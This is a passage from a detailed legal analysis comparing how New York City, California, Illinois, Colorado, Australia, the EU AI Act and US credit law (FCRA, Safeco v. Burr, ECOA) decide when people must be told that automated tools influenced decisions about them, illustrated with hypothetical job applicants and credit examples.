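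The agency's replies don't really address automation bias. A reviewer who meets all three conditions can still follow the score nearly every time, and the applicant would not be told about it.

### Illinois and the duty to disclose any use

Illinois avoids most of these difficulties by leaving out the threshold. Since January 2026, HB 3773 has required employers to give notice when they use AI in decisions about recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline, dismissal and other terms of employment. AI doesn't need to be a substantial factor, and Mondaq's *Illinois Employers Face AI Transparency Deadline Despite New Executive Order* concludes that notice is probably necessary if AI plays any role. Failing to give notice is a civil rights violation.

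In May 2026 the Illinois Department of Human Rights proposed detailed rules in its *Notice of Proposed Amendments* (2026). They would have defined use as any instance in which an AI system's output "influences or facilitates" one of these decisions. "Facilitates" is broad enough to cover a tool that saves a recruiter an hour of reading, even if she would have reached the same decision without it. The proposed rules' examples included scanning CVs for particular terms, aiming job advertisements at certain groups, analysing voices in recorded interviews, and assigning shifts that affect bonuses.

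The proposal was slightly narrower than a pure any-use test. An employer would not have had to disclose AI that helped to design a job posting or whose role was "merely incidental" to the decision. Spreadsheets, spell-checkers and similar software were also exempt unless they inferred something that could influence the decision.

Applicants would have received the notice with the job posting, and current employees every year. The notice would have named the product and its vendor, the decisions it affected, its purpose, the data it used and a person to contact. Employers would have had to keep records of their AI use for three years. The department didn't expect substantial costs, although the rules would have applied to every business in the state with at least one employee.

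On 2 June the department postponed the rules without setting a new date, saying it needed to keep working with other state agencies. Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026) stresses that the statute remains in force. Illinois employers must therefore give notice without official rules on its timing or contents. Seyfarth, a law firm that advises employers, also warned that the draft would have covered AI that played only a peripheral role and could have applied to far more uses than other states' laws do.

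A broad duty is easier to enforce. If students repeated the New York study in Illinois and found an employer with no notice, they could largely rule out that it was using AI in an exempt way. Either the employer doesn't use AI in these decisions or it is probably breaking the law, and a list of its software would usually show which.

### The four applicants in New York City, California and Illinois

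The firm that rejected Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev used a ranking to discard 340 of its 400 applicants without anyone reading their applications. That alone would require it to give advance notice in Illinois, in California if it is a covered business, and in New York City to applicants who live there. All four would get the same notice, as they would under European law.

The laws differ more when each applicant's encounter with AI is treated as the firm's only use of it. The table shows whether the firm would owe notice in each case.

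| How the firm used AI | New York City | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: low rank, file unread | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben: label seen before the file | Only if the label outweighed every other criterion or overruled another conclusion | Only if the recruiter's review was inadequate | Yes |
| Chloe: label seen after the decision | No | No | Probably |
| Dev: only an AI summary read | No | Probably | Yes |

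New York City and California could reach opposite results for Ben. If the label mattered most to the recruiter, New York City would require notice. California would still treat the decision as human if she read his file carefully, understood the tool and felt free to disagree with it. But if she glanced at his file for a few seconds and the firm could show that it gives experience more weight than the label, only California would require notice.

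The label couldn't outweigh or overrule anything in Chloe's case because it matched what the recruiter had already written. If the label had been "recommended" and the recruiter had changed her mind because of it, the tool would have overruled a human conclusion and New York City's rule would have applied, even though the change favoured Chloe. An Illinois employer has to decide whether to give notice before it knows what any label will be, so disclosing the tool would be safer if recruiters may reconsider after seeing a label.

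Dev's case exposes a gap in the kinds of output New York City's rule covers. The rule defines a simplified output as a prediction or classification, such as a score, tag, recommendation or ranking. A summary is probably neither, so the firm wouldn't owe Dev notice even though the recruiter read nothing else. In California, the recruiter's review probably fails because she never opened his application. The firm could cite the agency's remark that reviewers needn't analyse all information, but this is a weak defence because the application is the main evidence about an applicant.

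None of these laws requires the firm to tell any of the four, after rejecting them, what part the software played. In California, Ana could ask for her score and how the firm used it. The withdrawn Illinois rules gave summarising CVs as an example of a purpose employers would have to disclose. Under those rules, Dev would have known before applying that software might summarise his CV. He still wouldn't have known that the recruiter read only the summary.

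## Laws that ask whether AI contributed to the outcome: Colorado, Australia and the EU AI Act

From 1 January 2027, employers in Colorado will have to tell many rejected applicants what part software played in the rejection, even if the applicants don't ask. This applies even when a human made the decision, as long as the software's output contributed enough to it. Australia and the European Union have similar contribution tests, but Australia requires only a disclosure in a privacy policy, and most of the EU's rules don't apply yet.

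### From "substantial factor" to "materially influence"

Colorado's 2024 law covered AI that made an important decision about someone or was a "substantial factor" in making one. Under the law's broad definition, an output was a substantial factor if it assisted in making the decision and was capable of altering the outcome. Nobody had to show that it did alter the outcome. Ben's "not recommended" label would have qualified even if the recruiter would have rejected him without it, because a label she reads before his file could change her decision.

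Colorado never implemented this law, as Zweifel-Keegan notes. Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. According to the law firm Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, the new Act drops the compulsory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care, and focuses on transparency. The threshold therefore matters more than before, because an organisation whose tool falls below it has almost no duties under the Act.

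Under the Colorado General Assembly's new definition, an output "materially influences" a decision if it meets two conditions:

- It is a "non-de minimis factor" in making the decision. A de minimis factor is one too slight for the law to count.
- It affects the outcome, for example by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending or classifying, or by "otherwise meaningfully altering how a consequential decision is made".

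Colorado's law excludes incidental, trivial and clerical uses of AI. It covers only decisions about education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential government services. Unlike California, Colorado has no general exemption for small businesses.

### Whether the bar went up or down

Lawyers disagree about whether the new test is harder to meet than the old one. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*, which discusses an earlier draft with the same two conditions, calls the test a higher bar because under the 2024 law the AI only had to assist in the decision and be capable of altering it. The opposite view is that replacing "substantial" with "non-de minimis" seems to lower the bar, since in ordinary English a factor can be more than trifling but well short of substantial.

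The 2024 law defined "substantial" much more weakly than the word's ordinary meaning. A score that counted for 5% of an applicant's total could have been a substantial factor under that law if it could change the result of a close contest. The same score might or might not be de minimis under the current law. The two laws probably don't differ much in the weight they require.

The two tests may differ more in the effect they require, depending on how one reads the second condition. Its list of examples could mean that scoring an applicant is itself a way of affecting the outcome, in which case almost any score that a recruiter uses would meet the condition and the new test would be about as broad as the old one. Or it could mean that the score must have changed the result, so that an applicant the recruiter would have rejected anyway falls outside. Mondaq's description is correct on this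 narrower reading. The closing words of the definition add another difficulty, because a tool can change how a decision is made without changing the decision. For example, a recruiter who reads half as many files because of a ranking has changed her method, even if she hires the same person.

Colorado's law leaves less doubt than California's. CCIA's *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026), from a trade association of technology companies, describes Colorado's threshold as significantly lower than California's. The association asked for a presumption that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the Act if a human refers to their output but keeps full authority over the decision. That would bring Colorado close to a replacement test for such tools.

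### What the Act leaves out

Two exclusions concern summaries. One removes a tool from the definition of ADMT if a person uses it solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information "for human review of administrative processing". The other covers summaries that a system prepares for human review, as long as the system doesn't also produce a score, ranking, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the result.

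The first exclusion is oddly worded. A recruiter who reads a summary of Dev's CV is reviewing Dev, and it's a stretch to call that a review of administrative processing. An employer would still have a good chance of qualifying for one of the two exclusions, provided the summary contains no judgment about Dev.

The Act also excludes advertising, so an employer can use software to choose who sees a job advertisement without notifying the people who never saw it. It excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, and in employment it covers only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship. Drivers like those whose accounts Uber deactivated over alleged fraud would therefore probably get no notice in Colorado.

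Colorado mostly exempts hospitals and other health-care bodies covered by federal privacy law, except as employers. They must still give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, which they can include with other notices about patients' rights. The patient whose radiologist agreed with the software would learn that the hospital uses such tools, but not that one of them marked her scan. A hospital must give a more specific notice if it uses AI to decide who qualifies for financial help with a bill.

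### What an organisation must disclose

Colorado's notice after an adverse decision must explain the technology's role and how to find out the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. It must also explain how to correct errors and ask for a human review. Credit companies can sometimes meet these duties through the notices that federal law already requires.

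In August, the Colorado Department of Law proposed more detailed requirements in its *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*. Under this draft, the notice must describe what the tool did, what any human reviewers did, and the principal reasons for the outcome. If a score was one of those reasons, the notice must include it. An organisation that can't explain how its tool influenced the decision would be in breach, even if the system is opaque.

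The draft's examples vary in how much they would tell people about the automated system's influence. In one, an unsuccessful applicant learns that the employer gave an automated score the same weight as the scores from its human interviewers. He can see that the software mattered a good deal but didn't decide the result alone. In another, an employee refused a promotion learns that the employer used an automated system and that two people reviewed the decision. She can't tell from the notice whether the reviewers studied her record for an hour or approved the system's recommendation in seconds.

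People can correct factual errors in their data, but the Act gives them no right to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". Ben could correct a wrong employment date but couldn't demand that the firm remove his label. Under the draft, he could ask the firm to redo the decision with the right date, which might change his label.

### Meaningful human review as a remedy

In Europe and California, an organisation can avoid special duties by having a human review the case properly before deciding. Colorado uses human review mainly as a remedy. A person who suffers an adverse outcome can ask for meaningful human review afterwards, and the organisation must provide it "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must:

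- have the authority to approve, change or override the decision
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available
- have training in conducting such reviews
- understand the tool's purpose, limitations, types of input and principal factors
- not "default to the system output"

The last requirement addresses automation bias more directly than California's test does, though compliance will be hard to check. To make deference less likely, the August draft would require, where feasible, a reviewer who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. It would also bar automated decision-making tools from assisting in the review.

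Commercial reasonableness may not be a large loophole in the hiring example. Reading the 340 applications that nobody opened would take about 28 hours at five minutes each, but if only one in ten of those applicants asked for a review, the reading would take under three hours. The draft puts the burden on the organisation to show that review is unreasonable, and a firm that fills jobs regularly would have trouble showing that about three hours of reading is too much.

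Delay is a more serious problem for job applicants. The firm has 30 days to send the notice, and the draft would give it 45 more to complete a review once someone requests one. Ana could wait 75 days, plus the time she took to make the request, and by then someone else would probably have the job. The draft would suspend an adverse outcome during the review "where possible", which is more likely to help a tenant whose landlord won't renew the lease than a job applicant.

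A review can also be narrow. In one of the draft's examples, a shop's software refuses a customer a store credit card. The reviewer checks that the software worked as intended and that the customer's credit score was below the cut-off, but doesn't have to look at the underlying evidence. This review would catch a malfunction, but not a cut-off that makes little sense for this customer.

Rejected applicants can't sue under the Act. Only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, if the attorney general thinks a violation can be fixed, they must usually give the organisation sixty days to fix it before taking action.

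### Two definitions of a slight factor

The Act allows the attorney general to clarify what "materially influence" means but doesn't require him to. In August, the Colorado Department of Law set out two possible standards in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) and asked the public which one to adopt.

| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| An output is de minimis if | its impact on the outcome is only trifling, trivial or incidental | it is not a substantial factor |
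| If other factors mattered more | that alone doesn't make the output de minimis | the output may be de minimis, if independent factors played a significantly larger role |
| What to consider | whether the decision-maker saw the output first, reached the same result, saw the primary evidence and judged independently | whether the decision-maker analysed other information, how much more it mattered, whether it supported the outcome, and whether she had the knowledge and authority to decide |
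| Evidence that rebuts the presumption | a judgment recorded before the output was available, an output nobody viewed, a decision that departed from it, a documented cut-off applied consistently, or other proof of independence | an independent review of substantial other information that supported the outcome, by someone with the knowledge and authority to decide |

Both standards contain the same presumption. It applies to an output that limits the options, sets a threshold, or gives a score, ranking, recommendation or other inference. The department would presume that such an output materially influenced the decision if three things are true:

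1. The output is about the affected person.
2. The decision-maker saw it before or while deciding, or it screened the information available to her.
3. The outcome is consistent with it.

The organisation can then produce evidence to rebut the presumption.

Standard 2 brings back the phrase "substantial factor", which the legislature had just repealed, but without its weak definition. Under Standard 2, a factor can fail to be substantial because something else mattered significantly more. If an interview counts for 80% of an applicant's total and a tool's score for 20%, the score can still decide between two finalists who interviewed equally well. The score would have been a substantial factor in 2024 and would be more than trifling under Standard 1, but an employer could plausibly call it de minimis under Standard 2.

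Standard 2 probably doesn't fit the Act. Many factors are neither trivial nor substantial, and the ordinary meaning of "non-de minimis" includes them. Standard 2 excludes them by treating everything below "substantial" as too slight to count. A court might accept this as a clarification, or might decide that the department had rewritten the statute.

Standard 2 also makes Colorado's test more like California's. Evidence that the reviewer had authority, knew the subject and looked at other information would help an organisation avoid the duty to disclose, even if the output was the deciding factor. An important difference is that in Colorado the organisation would have to show that the other information supported the outcome.

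### The four applicants in Colorado

The firm plans to use its ranking to discard most applications unread, so either standard would require it to notify all applicants in advance. The table shows which applicants would also get a notice explaining the tool's role after they are rejected.

| Applicant | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: low rank, file unread | Yes | Yes |
| Ben: label seen before the file | Probably | Probably not, if the recruiter studied his file and it supported rejection |
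| Chloe: label seen after the decision | No | No |
| Dev: only an AI summary read | Only if the summary went beyond summarising | Only if the summary went beyond summarising |

Ana's ranking was the only reason her file didn't reach the recruiter. The firm might make two arguments under Standard 1, but both fail. It could say that the recruiter never viewed Ana's score, which is on the list of rebuttal evidence. But that evidence is meant to show that the output wasn't part of the decision, and here it was the whole basis for it. The firm could also say that it applied a documented cut-off by reading only the top 60. But the exception is for factors other than the output, such as a minimum grade average, and this cut-off depends entirely on the tool's ranking.

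The choice of standard matters most for Ben. The recruiter saw his label first and reached the result it recommended, so the presumption applies. Under Standard 1, the firm needs evidence that her judgment was independent of the label, which is hard to provide because she read the label before forming a view. Under Standard 2, it mostly needs to show that she studied a file that justified rejection. Many files would justify either decision, particularly near the bottom of a shortlist, and a label is most likely to affect the outcome in those cases.

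Chloe is an easy case because the recruiter recorded her decision before she saw the label, which counts as evidence against material influence under Standard 1. Employers therefore have a practical way to keep decisions in human hands, which is to have recruiters write down a view before they see the label. They have less reason to do this under Standard 2, because they can still rely on a recruiter's reading of the file if she saw the label first.

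Both standards also exclude tools that only summarise. They would cover Dev if his summary included an "other inference", which the department defines as an opinion, characterisation or non-objective conclusion. "Seems to lack ambition" would probably qualify. A summary that left out his best qualification might not, although the omission could harm him more than the remark. California would probably require notice for Dev, but Colorado's test, though broader, may not cover him because his summary isn't the kind of output it applies to.

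### Agreement and causation

The department issued a revised draft on 6 October 2026. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) writes for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, that the department has adopted Standard 2, a choice he supports. SIFMA, the securities industry's association, had asked for Standard 2, with changes to strengthen it, in its *Comment Letter Colorado ADMT Draft Rules September 3 2026* (2026).

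The Chamber still objects to the presumption, which it says "conflates correlation with causation". The presumption applies even when a trained reviewer studies the evidence, reaches her own conclusion and then finds that the tool agrees. The Chamber adds, with some justification, that this penalises accuracy. The better a tool is, the more often it will agree with good reviewers, and so the more often the presumption will apply to reviewers it didn't influence. The Act requires the tool's output to affect the outcome, and agreement doesn't establish that it did.

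But a presumption only determines who has to produce evidence when the cause is uncertain, so it doesn't depend on agreement proving causation. The employer knows who opened the file, when, and what that person wrote down, while the applicant knows only that she didn't get the job. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned similarly when it resolved doubts about shareholders' votes in the shareholders' favour, partly because management controlled the information. An employer that can't rebut the presumption has to send a notice and offer a review where that is reasonable, but it doesn't have to reverse the decision.

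The Chamber wants to remove the consistency condition and make the reviewer's authority, knowledge and independent review the main test. That would move Colorado even closer to California. Deleting the condition without replacing it would move Colorado further from California, because the presumption would then apply whether or not the decision matched the output.

The condition can also exclude people whom the software affected. Suppose a landlord would normally charge a $1,500 deposit, software recommends $2,500, and he settles on $2,000. He could argue that the presumption doesn't apply because he departed from the recommendation, even though the software raised the tenant's deposit by $500. Comparing the final decision with the software's recommendation isn't enough to identify such cases.

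Privacy and consumer groups worry more about organisations that escape the rules. In July, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked the department to close loopholes in the Act. They weren't satisfied with the October draft. At the hearing that month, EPIC's Kara Williams testified that many of the rules would let organisations "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm.

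This concern supports keeping the presumption. New York City let employers decide how much weight a tool had, and applicants could rarely find out whether the law covered them. Colorado's presumption at least gives employers a reason to keep evidence. As in California, though, the employer judges first whether its evidence is good enough, and an applicant who gets no notice has no reason to complain to the attorney general.

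The harder the presumption is to rebut, the stronger the Chamber's objection and the less serious EPIC's concern. Standard 2 already makes rebuttal fairly easy for any employer whose recruiters read the files, so there is little reason to weaken the presumption further.

### Rules still in draft and a lawsuit

The rules were still a draft at the 26 October hearing, where business groups asked for changes and complained about the tight timetable, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The Chamber expected the final version only shortly before the Act takes effect, and wanted at least twelve months to comply after that. The attorney general has offered to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", which the Chamber considers too vague to plan around. The Act sets a start date of 1 January 2027 and does not make it conditional on the rules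 being ready, although Davis Polk describes it that way.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 over the 2024 law. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported in October that the case was continuing and enforcement was suspended. It isn't clear that a suspension won in a challenge to the old law would protect organisations from the new one. The attorney general's statement about his enforcement priorities suggests that he expects to enforce the new law.

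### Australia's line in the privacy policy

Australia's rule, part of its Privacy Act, starts on 10 December 2026. It applies when an organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it. The program must use personal information about the affected person, and the decision must be one that could reasonably be expected to significantly affect that person's rights or interests. The rule isn't limited to AI, so it can cover a simple program that applies fixed criteria.

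The Australian privacy regulator reads "substantially and directly related" as covering a program whose output is a key factor in a human's decision. California used almost the same idea in the draft it later abandoned. The Australian threshold is lower than one that requires the program to replace human decision-making, since a human can still make the decision. It is probably higher than Colorado's Standard 1, under which a factor can count without being a key one.

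On this reading, Ana's ranking qualifies. Ben's label qualifies if it was a key factor for the recruiter, and Chloe's doesn't. Dev's summary probably does, because it was the only thing the recruiter read about him and the Australian rule doesn't specifically exclude summaries.

None of them would receive an individual notice. The organisation only has to state in its privacy policy what kinds of personal information its programs use, what kinds of decisions the programs make alone, and what kinds they contribute to substantially and directly. The rule doesn't require an explanation after a rejection or create a right to human review. Most businesses with an annual turnover of A$3 million or less are exempt from the Privacy Act.

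This duty does little to help someone contest a decision. An applicant who read the policy would learn that the firm uses software in recruitment, but not whether it affected the decision about her. But because an organisation must disclose the practice whether the program decides alone or is a key factor in a human's decision, it gains little by adding a token reviewer. It can still understate the program's role by listing a decision as computer-assisted when nobody really reviews it, or by denying that the output is a key factor.

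### The EU's test for the system

The EU's AI Act also uses the idea of material influence, but to classify a system before anyone uses it on a particular person. The Act lists uses that are normally "high-risk", including recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Under Article 6(3), a system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The Act's preamble describes a system without material influence as one that has no impact on the substance, and therefore the outcome, of the decision.

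The exemption is available only for a system intended to do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a human has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it fits one of these descriptions. The tool that ranked and labelled the applicants evaluates their personal characteristics, so it would be high-risk however little attention the recruiter paid to it, and nobody would have to establish how Ben's label affected her thinking.

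Dev's case is again the difficult one. A developer could say that a summarising tool only prepares for the recruiter's assessment. If the tool also rates Dev's suitability, it is probably profiling him, and the exemption would not apply. The developer decides whether the exemption applies based on the tool's intended use, and may not know that a recruiter will read only the summaries.

### Notice and explanation under the AI Act

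Article 26(11) requires an organisation to inform people when it uses one of the listed high-risk systems to make, or assist in making, decisions about them, whatever weight the output carries. For these systems, this comes close to an any-use test. The firm would probably have to inform even Chloe, since it uses the tool to assist with hiring, but the article doesn't require it to say how much the output mattered.

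Article 86 gives some people the right to have an organisation explain an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that the organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of most listed high-risk systems. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Someone like the Austrian phone customer could learn from the explanation how much her score mattered to the phone company.

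How much the output must have contributed is uncertain. The article covers decisions made "on the basis of" the output, which could include decisions where it was one of several grounds. The preamble refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output. A preamble can help courts interpret an article but can't override it. If courts follow the preamble here, the firm could refuse Ben an explanation by saying that his file mattered more than his label. The firm's own account of the tool's role would then determine whether Ben had a right to ask about that role.

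Articles 6 and 26 were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed in May to postpone this until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which has a start date of 2 August 2026. But it only covers high-risk systems, and the rules that make a recruitment tool high-risk don't apply yet, so a rejected applicant probably can't rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

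## Credit and insurance: notices triggered by causes and reasons

American law required lenders and insurers to notify people about unfavourable decisions decades before Colorado passed its AI Act. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 requires a company to send a notice if information from a credit agency led to an unfavourable decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, which bans discrimination in lending, requires a lender to give its main reasons for a refusal. Both duties apply whether or not AI had a part in the decision.

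### Where the information came from

The FCRA requires an adverse action notice when a company refuses someone, or offers worse terms, "based in whole or in part on" a consumer report, which is, broadly, information from a credit agency about someone's creditworthiness. The notice must tell the person what the company decided, how to reach the agency, and that they can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. According to the Federal Reserve, the company must also disclose any credit score it used.

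Similar refusals can lead to different notices because the duty depends on the source of the information. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of a lender that refuses a borrower a loan after looking at her rental history. Her rights depend on how the lender got that history. If a consumer report contributed to the refusal, the lender must name the company that supplied the report.

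AI can influence a credit decision with or without triggering an FCRA notice. Suppose a bank's own model assesses an applicant using only her application form and her existing account with the bank. The bank hasn't used a consumer report, so it doesn't owe her an FCRA notice about one, however much the model influenced the decision. If the bank also feeds a credit report into the model, it may owe her a notice, but the notice will identify the credit agency and needn't mention the model.

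### The GEICO customer who was owed no notice

The statute doesn't say how much the report must have mattered. The U.S. Supreme Court considered that question in *Safeco Insurance Co. of America et al. v. Burr et al* (2007), which combined cases against two car insurers.

GEICO sold insurance through four companies, two with cheap "preferred" policies, one with standard policies and one for high-risk drivers. When someone phoned for a quote, an agent obtained a credit score, and a computer program determined the company and the price. GEICO once sent a notice to everyone who wasn't offered a preferred policy. Later it compared each result with the one a "neutral" score, calculated without any credit history, would have produced, and sent notices only to customers who would have done better with the neutral score.

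GEICO sold Ajene Edo a standard policy. A better credit score would have got him a preferred one, but GEICO sent him no notice because a neutral score would have left him with the same company at the same price. Edo sued on behalf of similar customers. He claimed no actual loss, but the FCRA allows damages of $100 to $1,000 for a wilful violation, plus punitive damages. A federal appeals court agreed that GEICO owed a notice to anyone who would have paid less with a more favourable report.

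The Supreme Court reversed that decision. Seven of the nine justices held that a price is "based on" a credit report only if the report was a necessary condition of the higher price. They gave the example of a driver whose record is so bad that every insurer would charge him the maximum regardless of his credit. If an insurer also checks his credit report, the report does not affect his price.

The justices admitted that the words "in part" could cover any report that an insurer considered, but they saw little point in the words "based on" if merely looking at a report was enough. They thought Congress wanted to prompt a challenge only when the customer "would gain something if the challenge succeeded". On this reading, "in part" still covers a report that is one of several necessary causes. For example, an accident and a poor credit score might together push a driver into a higher price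 band when neither would have done so alone.

Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, disagreed with the majority. He thought that what a company did matters more than what it might have done, so an insurer that reviews a credit report and then charges more has based the price on the report. His reading is close to an any-use test, while the majority applied a demanding contribution test that requires the report to have changed the result.

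The other insurer, Safeco, had sent no notices to new customers. It argued that a first quote can't be an "increase" in price because there is no earlier price to compare it with. The justices rejected this argument, using the government's example of a petrol station owner who charges more than the posted price to drivers he dislikes. Such a driver pays an increased price even on his first visit. But Safeco escaped liability for a wilful violation, because the statute was unclear and Safeco's reading of it was not unreasonable. An unclear threshold can therefore leave companies room to decide that they owe no notice, and also make penalties less likely if they are wrong.

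### How the baseline determines who gets a notice

Deciding whether a credit report raised the price requires another price for comparison. GEICO proposed using the price with a neutral score, while Edo and the federal government preferred the price with the best possible score. The majority chose the neutral score.

To see what depended on this choice, suppose an insurer charges $800, $1,000 or $1,300 a year, and a neutral score would put most drivers in the $1,000 band.

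| Customer | Price | Notice if the baseline is a neutral score | Notice if the baseline is the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor credit | $1,300 | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary credit, like Edo | $1,000 | No | Yes |
| Excellent credit, but the report includes a stranger's debt | $1,000 | No | Yes |
| Excellent credit, accurately reported | $800 | No | No |
| Terrible driving record, so credit makes no difference | $1,300 | No | No |

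The customer with the stranger's debt is the most troubling case. She pays $200 a year too much because of a mistake, and she would gain by challenging it. The majority said Congress wanted people to get a notice in that situation. The justices conceded that their baseline would leave some people like her uninformed. They didn't know how many, but thought the alternative was worse.

They worried about the number of notices. Justice Stephen Breyer had warned at the hearing of "tens of millions of notices", according to PropertyCasualty360's *Top Court Grills Credit Score Challengers* (2007). He had read on the internet that perhaps 99% of consumers have less than a perfect credit rating. In its ruling, the Court predicted that people would treat such common notices like junk mail. This is a sensible guess about how people behave, like the Court's earlier fear of burying shareholders in trivia,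 but the ruling cites no measurements of whether people read the notices.

Stevens had a different objection (full text on FindLaw). Federal law lets each company choose its own neutral score, and he expected companies to base it on applicants with no credit history, who tend to be poor risks. The neutral score would then often be low, and many people with better scores would never learn that their credit was costing them money. In the invented example, the insurer could pick a neutral score low enough to put drivers in the $1,300 band. Then nobody would get a notice, not even the customer with poor credit, although no price had changed.

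Competition gives insurers some reason not to use a low neutral score when deciding who gets a notice. Several states let insurers use a neutral score to price policies for people without a credit history. An insurer that used the same low score for both purposes would have to charge those customers more and might lose them to a competitor. But that risk gives the insurer no reason to choose the score that would best inform people about mistakes in their reports.

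The baseline also changes at renewal, when it becomes the customer's previous price. If a falling credit score raises an existing customer's price from $800 to $1,000, she gets a notice, but a new customer with the same score and the same $1,000 price does not.

A third baseline applies to loans. Lenders often charge riskier borrowers more, which is called risk-based pricing, and the FTC (2021), the US consumer protection regulator, traces the notice rule for it to a 2003 amendment to the FCRA. Under the rules in the Federal Register, in force since 2011, a lender must generally give a borrower a notice if it uses a consumer report and gives her materially worse terms than the best available to "a substantial proportion of consumers". Suppose 40% of a lender's customers pay 6% interest, and a borrower gets a loan at 9% because of her credit report. The lender would probably have to give her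 a notice even if someone with no credit history would have paid 10%. Edo might well have been entitled to a notice too if he had been borrowing money instead of buying insurance. Lenders can give borrowers their credit scores with some explanation instead of this notice.

### The same test for an AI score

A legislature could copy the Safeco test into an AI law, so that people would get a notice only if the AI's output left them worse off than they would have been without it. This would come closer to testing actual influence than any of the AI laws in Colorado, California or Europe, but it would be much harder to apply to decisions made by humans.

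GEICO could apply the test because a computer set its prices, so it only had to run Edo's application again with a different score. A lender whose software refuses applicants automatically could do the same. But the recruiter can't reread Ben's file as if she had never seen his label.

Even when a ranking is fully automatic, whether the firm owes a notice depends on the choice of baseline. If a neutral score means a typical score, it would have put Ana near 200th of the 400 applicants, still far below the 60 whose files the recruiter read. The same is true of all 340 applicants whose files went unread, so on this baseline the firm would owe none of them a notice, although the tool alone had ruled them out.

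The result changes if the comparison is with no tool at all. If the recruiter would have read all 400 files, the firm has to guess how she would have judged Ana's. If she would have opened 60 at random, Ana's file would have had a 15% chance of being read. The tool removed that chance, but nobody can say it was a necessary condition of Ana's rejection. A test designed for insurance prices, where one customer's price needn't affect another's, doesn't suit a competition for a few places.

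The test can also miss decisions that have more than one sufficient cause. Suppose a lender uses two AI scores, one for fraud and one for repayment, and refuses anyone who fails either. An applicant fails both because each relies on the same wrong address. Either score alone would have ruled him out, so neither was necessary. He gets a notice only if the law treats the two scores together. Any AI law that adopted the Safeco test would need to specify which outputs to remove and what to replace them with.

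### The principal reasons for a refusal

ECOA doesn't require these comparisons. A lender that refuses credit must either give its reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them, whatever information it used and wherever it got it. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the reasons to be specific. According to the text quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B Adverse Action*, a lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or that the decision followed its internal standards.

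The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of Regulation B, publishes an official commentary on these requirements. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the lender must disclose the principal reasons, which must accurately describe factors it considered or scored. It must disclose a factor such as the age of the applicant's car even if she can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. It doesn't have to explain how the factor counted against her, so it can list "length of residence" without saying that she had lived there too briefly. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

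The commentary also covers decisions that combine a score with human judgment. For example, a bank might refuse applicants who score below 60, approve those above 70 unless a loan officer objects, and leave the rest to the officer.

- An applicant who scores 55 gets reasons taken from the score.
- One who scores 65, and whom the officer then refuses, gets reasons from both the score and the officer's review.
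- One who scores 75, and whom the officer refuses after reading the file, gets reasons only from the officer's review, even if the score used the same factors.

To follow these rules, the bank has to work out which part of the process the applicant failed, but it doesn't have to tell her. A letter giving "length of employment" as the reason would look the same whether that reason came from software or a person.

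### Two ways to find the reasons in a score

In a simple scoring system, each factor earns the applicant some points. Under the commentary, a lender can find the principal reasons for a low total by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The principal reasons are the factors on which she falls furthest below the average. The lender can also use another method if it gives substantially similar results to one of these.

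The two methods can disagree, as in this example:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 20 | 35 | 15 | 50 | 30 |
| Card use | 30 | 50 | 20 | 50 | 20 |

The applicant's main problem depends on whom she is compared with, even though nothing about her or the scoring system changes. Compared with people who just passed, she falls furthest short on card use, by 20 points. Compared with all applicants, she falls furthest short on length of credit history, by 30 points. Her short history looks less serious in the first comparison because many people evidently pass with a fairly short one.

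If the lender lists both factors, only their order differs. But a real system may score a dozen factors, and a lender that lists four can include a factor under one method and omit it under the other. The omission matters because the applicant may be able to reduce her card use within months, while building a longer credit history takes years. Comparing her with applicants who just passed is probably more useful if she wants to be approved next time, since she needs to match their scores.

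A principal reason also needn't be a cause in the Safeco sense. Suppose these are the only two factors, the pass mark is 84, and the applicant has 50 points. Raising her card-use points to 50 would bring her total to 70, and raising her credit-history points to 50 instead would bring it to 80. Both factors are honest reasons for the refusal, but correcting either one alone, even the one listed first in the letter, wouldn't get her the loan.

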